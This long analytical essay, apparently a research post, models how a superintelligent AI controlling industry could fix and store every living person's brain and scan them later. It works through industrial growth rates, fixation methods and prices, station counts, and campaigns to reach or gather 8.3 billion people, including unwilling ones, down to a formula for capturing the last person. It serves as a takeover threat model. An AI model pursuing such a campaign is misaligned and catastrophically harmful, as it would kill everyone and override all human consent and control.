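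The starting stock matters much less. Starting with ten million microscopes instead of 10,000 would save ten doublings, which is ten years if the stock doubles every year and ten months if it doubles every month.

### How fast an automated industry could double

The best-documented estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow come from Binder (2026), *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables of the buildings and machines each industry uses. Binder calculates that if robots did all the work and all output went back into growth, the economy could copy itself roughly once a year with American production methods from 2017 and no new technology.

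Today's economy grows far more slowly because new factories need human workers, who can't be manufactured. Binder estimates that a $30,000 robot could replace $30-an-hour labour around the clock and pay for itself in six weeks. Robots and computers would be such a small part of the cost of growth that even a tenfold rise in their price would make little difference to the yearly doubling. Doubling would take a year because of the time needed to make machinery, metals, buildings and power stations. An economy that put only half its output into growth would double every 20 months.

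Growth would start more slowly than this. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* models the move from today's American economy, which makes plenty of consumer goods and few machine tools, to one built for growth. In its model, energy production takes about four years after full automation to double, and about two more to double again. Energy is slow because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Machinery production, which starts small, doubles within months. Microscope production would probably also grow quickly at first, since a few thousand factories could switch to making them long before the whole economy had grown. After that, the fleet could probably grow only as fast as the industry supplying its materials and power.

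*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* estimates that known methods could speed up growth to a doubling time of four to eight months. An economy without human workers could do without offices, canteens and payroll departments. It could use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine designed to last 30 years is a waste when output doubles every year. It could also return to older production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne of steel, which is a worthwhile trade if robots are cheap.

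Delays make it hard to go much faster. Suppose that machinery makes a times its own value in new machinery each year, and that each new machine starts work only after a delay L, because someone has to build and test the factory around it. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a × e^(−g × L)

With a = 2 and no delay, the stock doubles every four months. A six-month delay stretches this to seven. Machinery ten times as productive (a = 20) would double in 13 days without the delay, but in about two and a half months with it. To double every month despite a six-month delay, machinery would have to produce its own value every 16 hours. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder's first post supposes that robot crews working day and night might finish such buildings in three to six months. Materials arrive gradually during construction, so the effective delay is about half the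 construction time. Monthly doubling would therefore require much faster construction, or machines that need hardly any building around them.

Some people think that is possible. A commenter on Part 3 described a calculation in which a machine shop that copies itself doubles in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run five times as fast when everything is a fifth of the size. The small economy could then build a full-sized one. Another commenter replied that different parts of construction scale differently, so the total gain is unclear. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week and the limits that natural resources would set. Their last stage of industrial growth depends on machines that build with atomic precision,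 whose feasibility is a separate question.

The usual evidence for very fast copying comes from biology. A commenter on Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that fruit flies can double their biomass every one to three days, and proposed growing large living robots from such small, fast-breeding creatures. Fruit flies show that physical things can copy themselves within days, but they do it by eating food that other organisms have made, whereas a microscope industry would have to mine ore and grind lenses.

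Chips are the main point of dispute among those who accept that full automation would speed up growth. One reader of Part 1 argued that chip-making, a very complex industry with long lead times, could hold everything else back, though perhaps only after a few doublings. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment needed and that an economy could make up for long lead times by expanding the industry more, but he said he had not investigated the point in detail. The objection would apply directly to the microscope fleet because every microscope needs a camera sensor and a control computer, although camera sensors don't need the most advanced factories.

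Other evidence supports the general picture more than the exact number. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude from a review of growth models that automating production so that machines can copy themselves would dramatically raise the growth rate, even if humans still did the research. The research group Epoch AI, which Binder cites, analyzed the supply chains for robot parts and found doubling times of 10 to 16 months for established kinds of robot. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. That matters less for scanning, because the scenario already includes a superintelligence in control of industry.

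An AI that controlled the whole economy could expand industry in general and switch to making microscopes near the end, rather than growing its fleet from 10,000 microscopes. According to Part 2, this is the quickest way to make a large amount of any product. If the economy doubled every year and microscopes cost $200,000 each, the AI could grow the economy for about 16 years and then make only microscopes for three, finishing the scans after 19 years. The slow start would add about four more years. This estimate is rough because it uses present prices to measure how much industrial capacity it takes to make a microscope.

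By then the economy would be some 50,000 times its present size. At today's energy use per unit of output, it would consume about six times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growth on Earth would run out of energy after about ten doublings, or sooner if the AI left some of the planet uncovered. Binder's treatment of scarce resources does not settle this, because it considers only the first several doublings. Over that range, Binder finds that poorer ores would barely slow growth, that oil would run short once the economy had grown fourfold, and that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

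Better microscopes therefore help more than faster factories. If a microscope of the same price and power use worked a thousand times as fast, the job would shrink to 130 billion microscope-years. The same plan would then take about nine years with yearly doubling, or 13 with the slow start. The microscopes would use about as much electricity as the world now uses in 18 years, which a much larger economy could supply. Replacing laboratory cameras with large numbers of cheap sensors might provide part of the speedup, but nobody has designed such a microscope, and it would still be limited by how brightly dyes can glow.

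### Storing the result

The extracted data, at about 2 petabytes per person, would total roughly 17 yottabytes for everyone (a yottabyte is a trillion terabytes). The raw data would total between 2 × 10^30 and 2 × 10^31 bytes, depending on the voxel size and the number of bytes per voxel. At a round figure of 10^31 bytes, the raw data would take up about 600,000 times as much space as the extracted data.

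The world's storage devices probably hold between 10 and 20 zettabytes in total, and a zettabyte is a thousandth of a yottabyte. The extracted data would therefore need about a thousand times the present supply. At the 2023 hard-disk price of $11 per terabyte, storing them would cost about $190 trillion, which is a year and a half of world output but a tiny fraction of the cost of the microscopes. Storing 10^31 bytes of images would cost $1.1 × 10^20, about four times as much as the one-year fleet.

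DNA could hold the same data in far less space. In laboratory tests, researchers have stored data in DNA at about 215 petabytes per gram, and the theoretical limit is around two thousand times higher. At the tested density, one person's extracted data would weigh a hundredth of a gram and everyone's would weigh about 80 tonnes. Everyone's raw images would weigh 47 million tonnes at the tested density, or about 22,000 tonnes at the theoretical limit. Writing DNA is still slow and expensive, so it might suit a finished archive but not the stream of images from a working microscope. Collins and colleagues also mention quartz glass that a laser marks with data.

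That stream is the reason to shrink the images as the microscope takes them. With Collins and colleagues' voxel size and one byte per voxel, each microscope would produce about 13 petabytes a year. It would fill a 30-terabyte disk in under a day, and a year's disks would cost about $140,000, nearly as much as the microscope. The one-year fleet would fill all the world's storage in less than half a second.

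Even compressed at the 128-to-1 ratio mentioned earlier, the smaller raw data set would take up about 13,000 yottabytes and cost more than a thousand years of world output to store, so the computers beside each microscope would have to trace the neurons and then delete most of the images. They would need to keep the images of each tissue block's outer layer until they had joined the fibres that cross into the neighbouring block, which might not reach a microscope until days later. A layer one micrometre thick makes up only 0.6 per cent of a cubic-millimetre block.

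Tracing mistakes can't be corrected once the images are deleted, so an AI might keep compressed images of a sample of brains to check whether the tracing had missed something important. Keeping them for one person in a thousand would take about 13 yottabytes, nearly as much as the extracted data for everyone.

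## Preserving brains first and scanning them later

Preserving everyone's brain might take a year or less if an AI could reach people in time, compared with decades for scanning them. At today's death rate, someone who waited twenty years for a scan would have about a 13 per cent chance of dying first (arithmetic). Once every brain was preserved and stored, scanning could take forty years or four hundred without reducing the number of people covered.

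Fixation kills the brain tissue, and no current technique can reverse that, as outside researchers stressed in Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026). Preservation is currently done on animals, donated bodies and terminally ill patients who have asked for it, and most of the figures below come from this work.

### Fixing a brain through its blood vessels

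Neuroscientists get the best results from *perfusion*, pumping chemical preservatives, called fixatives, through the brain's own blood vessels. Few neurons are more than a few hundredths of a millimetre from a capillary, so the fixative has very little distance to soak through. *Ex vivo, in situ perfusion protocol for human brain fixation* describes flushing a donated human brain with salt water through the arteries of the neck to clear out the blood, then pumping in a 4 per cent solution of paraformaldehyde, a form of formaldehyde. The procedure requires pumps, tubing, filters and somewhere to operate. According to Max Harms in *Nectome* (2026), Aurelia Song, who founded the brain-preservation company Nectome, first practised on pigs in the back of a converted rental truck.

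Perfusion has to start soon after death because the smallest vessels swell and clog once blood stops flowing, and the fixative can't get past the blockages. The limit is about twelve minutes according to Song in *Less Dead* (2026), or about fourteen according to a press report quoted in *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026). In 2021 Song and two assistants took 22 minutes to connect the pumps to a pig, but they have since done it in four and a half.

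Song's *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund* (2026) shows the effect of a longer delay. Song perfused the body of a 46-year-old donor 90 minutes after he died, and the fluid never reached some regions of his brain. Ken Hayworth, the neuroscientist who founded the Brain Preservation Foundation, looked at images from a region it did reach and thought nobody could trace the neurons there. Song believes this is the best-preserved whole human brain in the world, which would mean that nobody has yet preserved one well enough to map.

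### Fixing a brain by soaking it

Pathologists usually remove the brain and leave it in a container of fixative. The University of Pittsburgh's *Protocol For Autopsy Brains From Outside Institutions* specifies seven to ten days in 10 per cent formalin. This is slow but needs no pump and almost no attention. Some delay after death is also acceptable, because a pathologist looking for signs of disease can still use tissue with damage that would ruin a connectome. The protocol in Brain Support Network's *Mayo Clinic Jacksonville* sets a preferred limit of 12 hours between death and removal of the brain, and a maximum of 24.

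When a brain is soaked in fixative, the deepest tissue decays the longest because the fixative reaches it last. Electron microscopy of human brains preserved this way has shown many fine details intact near the surface, but there is less evidence about the middle. Fixed tissue keeps its structure for decades in fluid. Strong formaldehyde keeps altering it, though, so careful brain banks move the brain to a milder solution after the initial fixation.

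*Two paths toward improved structural preservation in brain banking* presents this as a choice between improving the high-quality, resource-intensive method and improving the one that scales. In its example, which involves freezing, one brain bank gave remote pathologists a simple protocol and kept a more complicated one for local donations, when trained staff were available. An AI could similarly use pumps for everyone it reached in time and jars for the rest.

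### Adding antifreeze

Song and Gregory Fahy combined fixation with antifreeze at 21st Century Medicine, a Californian company, and published the method, *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation*, in 2015 in a paper usually cited as McIntyre and Fahy. The operator first adds aldehydes, the family of fixatives that includes formaldehyde, then slowly raises the concentration of antifreeze over several hours and cools the brain until the fluid in it turns to glass instead of ice. Antifreeze alone draws water out of the cells and crushes them, but fixed tissue holds its shape long enough for the antifreeze to seep in.

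The pig brain shown in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* won a prize that required preserving the connectome of a whole large mammal brain. Hayworth watched Song preserve, cool and rewarm a rabbit brain and a pig brain over three days, and he sealed the samples whenever he had to leave them. He then imaged randomly chosen pieces from different regions at voxel sizes of 8 and 16 nanometres, which are fine enough for tracing by Collins and colleagues' standard. He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung followed neurons through the images and agreed that the brains qualified.

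That version began before death, which the law doesn't allow for people. From 2018 to 2025, Song adapted it to begin afterwards. Andrew Critch, of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, watched a test on a rat while the fund was considering a grant. Song waited five minutes after the rat's heart stopped, and then the washing, fixing and antifreeze took nine hours. Song kept half the brain at −32 °C and the other half in an oven at 60 °C for twelve hours. Critch picked eight slices at random, sent them to a laboratory in Berkeley and consulted several neuroscientists. He concluded that the neurons were traceable in both halves and recommended an investment of $550,000. The test involved only one rat, though Critch had every reason to look for faults. *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, reports similar quality in pigs.

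According to Song and Dever in *Brain Freeze*, every drop of 10 °C halves the speed of chemical reactions. By that rule, the oven test's twelve hours at 60 °C aged the tissue as much as about eight days at 20 °C or ten months at −32 °C would. *Less Dead* claims much longer storage times, of months at room temperature and centuries in the freezer. If the rule holds for fixed tissue, an AI could test a century of freezer storage by keeping tissue at 60 °C for about two months.

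Antifreeze can also be added by soaking the brain in it. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* describes soaking fixed brains in increasingly strong solutions, ending at 50 per cent ethylene glycol and 30 per cent sucrose. CT scans showed that the solution took about ten months to spread evenly through a whole human brain. Brains frozen too early had what looked like ice damage in the white matter. The brain can stay in a tank for those ten months because its structure is already fixed.

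### Freezing without a fixative

Cryonics organisations have offered preservation without fixatives for half a century. They perfuse the brain with antifreeze and keep it in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C. Apart from the nitrogen, the equipment is much the same as for preservation with fixatives. Harms estimates that the whole field preserves fewer than 50 people a year.

According to a preprint abstract from Fahy's group, reproduced by the Lifeboat Foundation, rabbit brains treated this way had no visible ice damage, but their cells had shrunk enough to distort and hide anatomical detail. Small samples from human brains looked dehydrated but mostly intact, and diluting the antifreeze restored the normal shapes of some neurons.

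People usually avoid fixatives because they hope to revive the brain biologically. Fixatives cross-link proteins irreversibly, and traditional cryonicists think this rules out restarting the tissue, according to the Cryonics Society. In 2025 a team revived electrical activity in frozen mouse brain tissue, though only in small samples (Future Timeline, 2026). The possibility of revival would be of little use to an AI that was only mapping brains, and glassy tissue would be harder to scan because it can crack if it cools or warms unevenly and form ice if it warms slowly.

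### Prices in 2026

Harms collected the preservation companies' prices in April 2026. The two cheapest entries in the table are for ordinary pathology and come from price lists in Brain Support Network's *Brain Autopsy Resources (when a brain donation is not possible)* and from INRL, a neuropathology laboratory at the University of Iowa.

| Provider | Price per person | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
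| Nectome | $250,000, or $100,000 in an early sale | Planned perfusion with fixative and antifreeze, whole body |
| Tomorrow Bio | about $220,000 | Cryopreservation in Europe |
| Alcor | $200,000, or $80,000 for the head | Cryopreservation with an emergency team |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | $36,000 to $59,000 | Fixation by perfusion or soaking |
| Cryonics Institute | $28,000 | Cryopreservation without an emergency team |
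| Private autopsy, Los Angeles | $3,800 | Brain autopsy and transport, no long-term storage |
| INRL | $100 fixed, $82.60 frozen | Processing and storing donated tissue |

Sparks, which has also traded as Oregon Cryonics and Oregon Brain Preservation, had preserved 21 people and 11 pets. Nectome had not yet preserved a client, but Hoodline reported in May that the company planned to invite terminally ill volunteers to Oregon within months. Harms hopes Nectome succeeds and bought two of its discount cards, but estimates a 45 per cent chance that full perfusion will fail in at least a quarter of its cases, because dying patients have older and sicker blood vessels than young pigs.

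At INRL's price for fixed tissue, preserving everyone would cost $830 billion, or 0.7 per cent of a year's world output. At the price of the Los Angeles autopsy it would cost a quarter of a year's output, and at Sparks's lowest price two and a half years' output (all arithmetic). The higher prices reflect skilled staff, small numbers and a fund for long-term care, and by Harms's reckoning Nectome's also includes a wide margin. An AI with robots would avoid most of these costs. Even at Sparks's lowest price, the total is about a ninety-thousandth of the cost of the one-year microscope fleet.

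### Stations for eight billion people

Suppose that a *station*, meaning one operating table with its pumps and robots, handles a person every four hours without a break. It would treat 2,190 people a year. Four hours is an assumption. Nectome's rat took nine, though a patient could move to a simpler pump once the fixative was in, and soaking would take hardly any station time at all. The number of stations needed for 8.3 billion people scales directly with the time per person (arithmetic):

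| Station time per person | People per station per year | Stations to finish in a year | Stations to finish in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (remove the brain and soak it) | 8,760 | 0.95 million | 12 million |
| 4 hours | 2,190 | 3.8 million | 46 million |
| 9 hours | 973 | 8.5 million | 104 million |

Haemodialysis is the closest procedure in ordinary medicine to brain preservation, since each session connects a patient's blood vessels to a pump for about four hours. More than three million people have three sessions a week, or roughly 500 million sessions a year. At one session per person, preserving everyone would take as many sessions as dialysis clinics now provide in about 17 years. Finishing in one month would require 200 times their present rate. Surgeons perform perhaps 300 million operations a year, so hospitals could not absorb the work either.

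Factories could build the stations, though. The car industry makes about 90 million vehicles a year. If a station were about as hard to build as a car, the same capacity could produce 3.8 million stations in two weeks or 46 million in six months. Scanning the brains by the same one-year deadline would take 35 million times as many machines. A station that drew two kilowatts for four hours would use eight kilowatt-hours per person, about a nine-millionth of the energy needed for the scan.

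Supplying the chemicals would be a bigger strain than supplying the machines. If each brain needed ten litres of fixative at 4 per cent, preserving everyone's brain would take 3.3 million tonnes of formaldehyde, about a sixth of the world's annual production. Soaking each brain in ten litres of antifreeze would take 46 million tonnes of ethylene glycol, at least a full year's world production. An AI could reuse much of the antifreeze, or skip it and keep the brains in fluid.

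An AI that preserved people's brains only when they died of other causes would need far fewer stations. At the present death rate, 27,000 would be enough if they were never idle. They would be idle most of the time, because deaths are scattered and perfusion has to start promptly, but even 2.7 million stations would be fewer than the one-year campaign needs. This would be the gentlest approach but also the slowest, taking about a century to cover everyone now alive.

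### Storing the brains

Everyone's brains together would weigh about 12 million tonnes. Ships carry around 12 billion tonnes of cargo a year, so the load equals about nine hours of world sea trade. Air freight would need about ten weeks to carry them at its present capacity.

Space would be easy to find as well. Storing each brain in a four-litre container, more than three times the brain's own volume, would take 33 million cubic metres in total. The world's refrigerated warehouses hold roughly 700 million cubic metres. If Song's oven test is a fair guide, fixed brains could also spend their first weeks unrefrigerated, so the AI wouldn't need every freezer ready on the first day.

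Storing whole bodies would take far more space. Nectome never stores a brain on its own, partly so that families can hold an ordinary funeral. At 50 kilograms each, everyone's bodies would weigh about 400 million tonnes and, with room for racks and aisles, could fill more than twice the world's refrigerated warehouses. Keeping them near −30 °C would still cost little. Harms estimates that a purpose-built store in Canada could do this for 10,000 bodies with less than $10,000 of energy a year. At a dollar each, cooling everyone would cost $8 billion a year. Harms's conservative figure for liquid nitrogen is $180 per person, or $1.5 trillion for everyone.

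### The case for preserving first

The argument came up in a forum exchange about whether an AI would keep humans around. One participant suggested that scanning would take too many resources early on, so the AI might need to keep people alive until later, and could house them in a space station with an apartment each. Another agreed that scanning might take a lot of resources at first, but replied that cryonics, or embedding brains in plastic, should take far fewer than the apartments. Neither calculated what preservation would require. By the first participant's estimate, the station would need about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, and the brains would fill a hundredth of one. So the reply seems right, and it weakens the hope that the difficulty of scanning would protect living people, because an AI that wanted only the information could preserve the brains with relatively few resources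 and scan them later.

Advocates of preservation make a related case to people planning their own deaths. *Questioning assumptions*, from a researcher at Oregon Brain Preservation, compares revival with genome sequencing, which was nearly inconceivable a century ago and now costs $200. It suggests that if revival ever became possible, its price might fall in the same way, so a small sum invested now could eventually pay for it. *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive* points to the San Diego Frozen Zoo, whose founder preserved material without a complete science of how to use it. For an AI, the same reasoning applies to read-out, because a preserved brain could later be scanned with microscopes a thousand times better than the first ones.

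Fixed tissue would also suit a large fleet of imaging machines. *Electron Imaging Technology for Whole Brain Neural Circuit Mapping* (Hayworth, 2012) sketches a process that turns a fixed, plastic-embedded brain into tapes carrying pillars of tissue, each 20 micrometres across. Many machines could then work on one brain, or one machine could sample many brains.

### What could go wrong

A brain can look well preserved but be useless, and nobody knows until it is imaged. Sparks says it has excellent images from selected samples but can't yet say under what conditions it reliably preserves connections across an entire human brain. Nectome's own slides show large unperfused areas in a brain treated only minutes later than a well-preserved one.

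An AI could check every brain by sampling. If about 300 random samples from a brain were all good, it could be 95 per cent sure that less than one per cent of that brain was bad (arithmetic). If each sample were a cube 50 micrometres across, the 300 would make up about a thirty-millionth of the brain, and one light-sheet microscope could image them in four or five hours. The check would therefore need about as many microscopes as stations.

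Its results would come late, however. The Berkeley laboratory took a week to prepare Critch's slices. In a month-long campaign, the AI would preserve almost two billion people before the first result, and in a year-long one about 160 million. Nobody can preserve a badly fixed brain again, which is a strong reason to run a small trial first, even in a hurry.

Fixation also stops the brain's electrical activity, and ions and some small molecules wash out with the fluids. *Does preservation make sense before we know how to revive* argues that the activity doesn't matter, because surgeons sometimes cool patients until it stops, and the patients recover. That is good evidence about activity but weaker evidence about chemistry, since cooling leaves the molecules in place. Song says that the method retains virtually all proteins, nucleic acids and lipids. Hayworth argued in 2012 that the connections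 and the visible sizes of synapses hold a person's memories and skills. Still, an older mission statement in the Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8* said that nobody had yet validated that preserved brains contain useful memories, and no one has since read a memory out of a preserved brain.

The choice of fixative can also limit how the brain is scanned later. Song and Fahy used heavy fixation with glutaraldehyde, a stronger relative of formaldehyde. This suits electron microscopes but makes it harder to get antibodies into the tissue and to swell it evenly. The fastest projected scanning method depends on swelling, so if the stored brains would not swell, the AI might have to use electron microscopes, which need about 30 times as many microscope-years. It would therefore have to choose a scanning method, at least roughly, before it preserved anyone.

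Finally, the preserved brains have to last until they are scanned, and unlike data, they can't be backed up. If fires, floods, leaks and failed freezers destroyed one brain in a thousand each year, about 400 million would be gone after fifty years (arithmetic). Splitting each brain between two sites would protect half of it from any one accident, but would require cutting through millions of fibres.

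## Reaching or gathering eight billion people

With enough machines, an AI could put a scanning station within an hour of nine in ten people in about a month, because that many already live within an hour of a town. Reaching everyone would take far longer, because the last few people would be remote, travelling or unwilling, and finding them could take several times as long as covering the first 99 per cent. Vaccination, testing and registration campaigns are a rough guide to both stages, although most needed only a few minutes of each person's time and relied on people turning up.

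### Fixed sites and mobile units

An AI could put stations at fixed sites and have people travel to them, or it could send out mobile units that each carry one station from person to person. If a station spends h hours on each person, then

fixed sites: time = longest journey + people × h ÷ (24 × stations)

mobile units: time = people × (h + m) ÷ (24 × units)

where m is the number of hours a unit needs to move and set up between one person and the next. Journeys to a fixed site use almost no machine time, because the stations can treat some people while others are on their way. The bottleneck is having enough stations in each place and enough transport to keep them busy. A mobile unit can't treat anyone while it is moving, so its bottleneck is the number of units, and every hour on the road adds to the number needed.

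The longer a treatment takes, the smaller the proportion of extra staff or machines needed to cover travel between homes. If an injection takes five minutes and the nurse needs ten minutes to reach the next house, a home-visiting campaign needs three times as many nurses as a clinic. If preserving a brain takes four hours and moving the unit takes one, the campaign needs 25 per cent more machines than a fixed site.

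A unit that handles 10 people a day would cover 300 in 30 days, so covering everyone in that time would take about 28 million units. Each person would get 2.4 hours, which is enough to remove the brain and start soaking it, with over an hour left to move to the next person. The pumping procedure takes four hours, so with an hour between people, a unit would handle fewer than five a day and the job would take 58 million units. Fixed sites would need the 46 million stations calculated earlier.

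To finish in 30 days, fixed sites would also have to receive 277 million people a day. A 50-seat bus making five full trips a day would bring in 250 people, so the job would take about 1.1 million buses, and the world has several million. Putting the stations in the right places would be harder. A town of 20,000 people would need 111 stations, and a city of ten million about 56,000.

### How far people live from a town

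Daniel Weiss and colleagues at Oxford combined road, rail, river and terrain data to estimate the travel time to the nearest city from almost every square kilometre of land. They counted only centres with at least 50,000 inhabitants as cities, according to Oxford's Big Data Institute. In 2015, 80.7 per cent of people lived within an hour of a city, according to Axios' *More than 80% of people live within one hour of a city* (2018). The share was 90.7 per cent in high-income countries and 50.9 per cent in low-income ones.

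Smaller towns could hold stations too. *Worldwide delineation of multi-tier city–regions* estimates from 2020 population data that only 8 per cent of people live more than an hour from a town of 20,000 or more. Three per cent live more than two hours away and 2 per cent more than three hours away, and 2 per cent of today's population is about 166 million people. The share living more than three hours from a town is much larger in some countries, such as Madagascar (a third), Zimbabwe (27 per cent) and South Sudan (22 per cent).

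All of these times assume motor transport. *Global maps of travel time to healthcare facilities* finds that 8.9 per cent of people can't reach a healthcare facility within an hour by vehicle, and 43.3 per cent, or 3.16 billion people, can't do so on foot. Fixed sites would therefore work for most of the world only if the AI also supplied the vehicles.

Distance alone would matter less for mobile units than these figures suggest, because most remote people live in villages and a unit would make the long drive only once per village. At four hours a person, a unit would spend 800 hours on a village of 200 people and perhaps eight hours driving there and back.

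### What real campaigns achieved

COVID-19 vaccination is the largest of these campaigns. At the end of June 2021, health workers had given just over 3 billion doses and were giving about 43 million a day, nearly half of them in China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus*. Fortune (2021) reported a rise from 2.2 to 2.5 billion doses in the week to 15 June, which also works out to about 43 million a day. At that rate, visiting 8.3 billion people once each would take a little over six months.

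China was much faster on its best reported day, 22 June, when it gave 23.6 million doses, according to the data company Airfinity, or one for every 60 people in the country. If every country had matched that rate, the world could have given everyone an injection in 60 days. But China's pace varied, and it had given only 11.4 million doses on 14 June.

Vaccination was very uneven across countries. In mid-June, 20.9 per cent of all people had received a dose, but only 0.8 per cent of those in low-income countries had. When the worldwide total reached 6.7 billion doses, still only 2.8 per cent of people in low-income countries had received one, and the worldwide daily rate had fallen to 20.5 million doses, according to a copy of Our World in Data's figures on MEDBOX. Much of the gap arose because richer countries bought most of the early vaccine. An AI that built its own stations would choose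 where to send them, so the gap is weak evidence of how hard poor countries are to reach.

India's polio days come closest to reaching a whole population at once. Families bring children under five to a nearby booth for two drops of vaccine, and over the next two days health workers go door to door to find children who missed it. For the national day on 28 June 2026, the state of Chhattisgarh planned to vaccinate 3.6 million children with 14,390 booths and over 57,000 workers, or 250 children per booth and about 63 per worker, according to The Hitavada's *C’garh to vaccinate 35.98 lakh children* (2026). India has 25.4 million newborns a year, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Celebrating the Power of Vaccines* (2026), which implies about 125 million children under five. Vaccinating all of them at the same staffing would take about two million workers.

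Booths reach most children quickly, but not all. Pune vaccinated 274,549 of its 308,656 young children against polio on one Sunday, or 89 per cent, according to Free Press Journal's *Pune Achieves 88.95% Polio Vaccination Coverage*. The city had put booths at brick kilns and construction sites, where migrant workers' children often live. Rural areas need more sites per child. The district of Washim used 996 booths for just over 100,000 children, according to News On AIR (2026), and nearby Yavatmal sent out about 150 mobile teams for remote areas and 34 transit teams for children who were travelling.

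In the 19 days from 14 May to 1 June 2020, Wuhan took throat swabs from 9,899,828 people to test for the coronavirus, reaching 92.9 per cent of residents aged six or over (Cao, Gan and colleagues, 2020, *Post-lockdown SARS-CoV-2 nucleic acid screening in nearly ten million residents of Wuhan*). That averages 521,000 people a day. The city ran up to 2,907 sites at once, and mobile teams went to the homes of people who couldn't walk. About 50,000 health professionals took part, one for every ten or so people swabbed each day. A swab takes less than a minute, but much of the work was transporting samples and keeping order. At the same ratio of staff to people, the whole world would need 42 million health workers, about two-thirds of those it has.

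Aadhaar, India's identity-number scheme, shows how long unhurried mass enrolment can take. The scheme, which records fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph, issued its first billion numbers in five and a half years, or about 500,000 a day, according to Business Standard's *Aadhaar enrollment crosses 1 billion mark*. At the time it could generate and send out 1.5 million a day, so it was running well below capacity. UIDAI (2017), the agency that runs the scheme, reported that by January 2017 it had 47,192 enrolment stations and was handling 700,000 to 800,000 requests a day, including updates to existing records, or about 16 per station.

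Of these campaigns, only UK Biobank's imaging project had appointments that took hours. The British health study scanned the brains, hearts and bones of 100,000 volunteers, who each spent about five hours at one of four centres. UK Biobank says the project took 11 years and cost over £60 million. *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants* (Littlejohns, Holliday and colleagues, 2020) reports that a centre with 12 staff handled about 17 people in a 12-hour day.

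At that rate, four centres could scan 100,000 people in four years. An earlier plan, in *Imaging in population science*, allowed six years with three or four centres, a 14-hour day and 21 people per centre. The project took longer mainly because the centres opened one at a time, in 2014, 2017, 2018 and 2020, and the pandemic came just as the last one opened. An AI campaign could be delayed in the same way if it had to wait for its stations, so the length of a one-month or one-year campaign should include the time spent building the fleet.

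The table compares the campaigns by dividing each target population by the daily rate (arithmetic).

| Campaign | What each person needed | Rate | Time to cover its own population at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polio drops, Pune | Two drops of vaccine | 274,549 in one day | Just over a day |
| Coronavirus tests, Wuhan, 2020 | Throat swab | 521,000 a day on average | 20 days |
| COVID-19 vaccination, China, 22 June 2021 | Injection | 23.6 million in one day | 60 days |
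| COVID-19 vaccination, world, June 2021 | Injection | 43 million a day | 6 months |
| Aadhaar, January 2017 | Fingerprints, iris scans, photograph | 700,000 to 800,000 requests a day | Nearly 5 years |
| UK Biobank imaging | Five-hour appointment | 25 a day on average | 55 years, for its 500,000 members |

Vaccination rates can't be applied directly to brain preservation, because preserving a brain takes hours of machine time. If each COVID-19 injection took ten minutes of a health worker's time, 43 million injections a day took about 7 million hours of work. Preserving everyone in a month at four hours each would take 1.1 billion station-hours a day, about 150 times as many hours as the vaccinations. Preserving everyone in a year would take about 13 times as many. The vaccination campaign therefore suggests that even human organisations could contact everyone once within a year, and that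 the difficult part would be providing the machines.

UK Biobank's £62 million budget works out at £620 an appointment. At that rate, giving everyone alive a similar appointment would cost roughly £5 trillion, or 6 per cent of a year's world output. Finishing in a year would take 1.3 million centres the size of UK Biobank's.

### The formula for the last people

While there are queues at every station, the number of people captured each day depends on the number of stations. Once the queues are gone, it depends on how quickly the AI can reach the people who are left. The simplest way to describe that stage is to suppose that each uncaptured person has the same chance of being reached on any given day. If the mean time to reach someone is τ (the Greek letter tau), then

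coverage = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

after a time t. The number of people left shrinks by the same proportion each day, so the campaign captures fewer and fewer people as it goes on. The table shows how long each level of coverage takes, using a τ of one month as an example.

| Coverage | Time | People left | Time if τ is one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7τ | 4.15 billion | 3 weeks |
| 90% | 2.3τ | 830 million | 10 weeks |
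| 99% | 4.6τ | 83 million | 4.6 months |
| 99.9% | 6.9τ | 8.3 million | 7 months |
| 99.9999% | 13.8τ | 8,300 | 14 months |
| All but one person | 23τ | 1 | 23 months |

The last row comes from the natural logarithm of 8.3 billion, about 22.8. Going from 99 per cent to the last person takes about 18τ, four times as long as reaching the first 99 per cent.

The two stages fit together in one formula. If the stations can capture K people a day and there are P people in all, the campaign runs at full speed until only K × τ people are left, then slows down. The time until only U people are left is

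time = P ÷ K − τ + τ × ln(K × τ ÷ U)

The fleet of 28 million mobile units has a K of 277 million a day, so it would finish in 30 days if there were always people waiting to be scanned. With a τ of seven days, it would reach 99 per cent coverage after 45 days and the last person after about 173. Adding more units would shorten only the first stage. Doubling the fleet would bring both milestones forward by about ten days.

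Wuhan's testing campaign left 7.1 per cent of people untested after 19 days, which implies a τ of 7.2 days (arithmetic) if the formula describes the campaign. The city probably wouldn't have reached 99 per cent after another two weeks, although under the formula it would have. Cao and colleagues think that most of the untested people had left before the lockdown to spend the New Year with their families, so more days of testing would not have found them.

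### Why the real tail is longer

People who are much harder to reach make up a growing share of those left as a campaign goes on. Suppose that 98 per cent of people have a τ of seven days and the other 2 per cent, roughly the share who live more than three hours from a town, have a τ of 70 days. Reaching the last person would then take 3.6 years, because that person is almost certain to come from the 2 per cent. Using the average τ, a little over eight days, in the formula would give only about six months (arithmetic).

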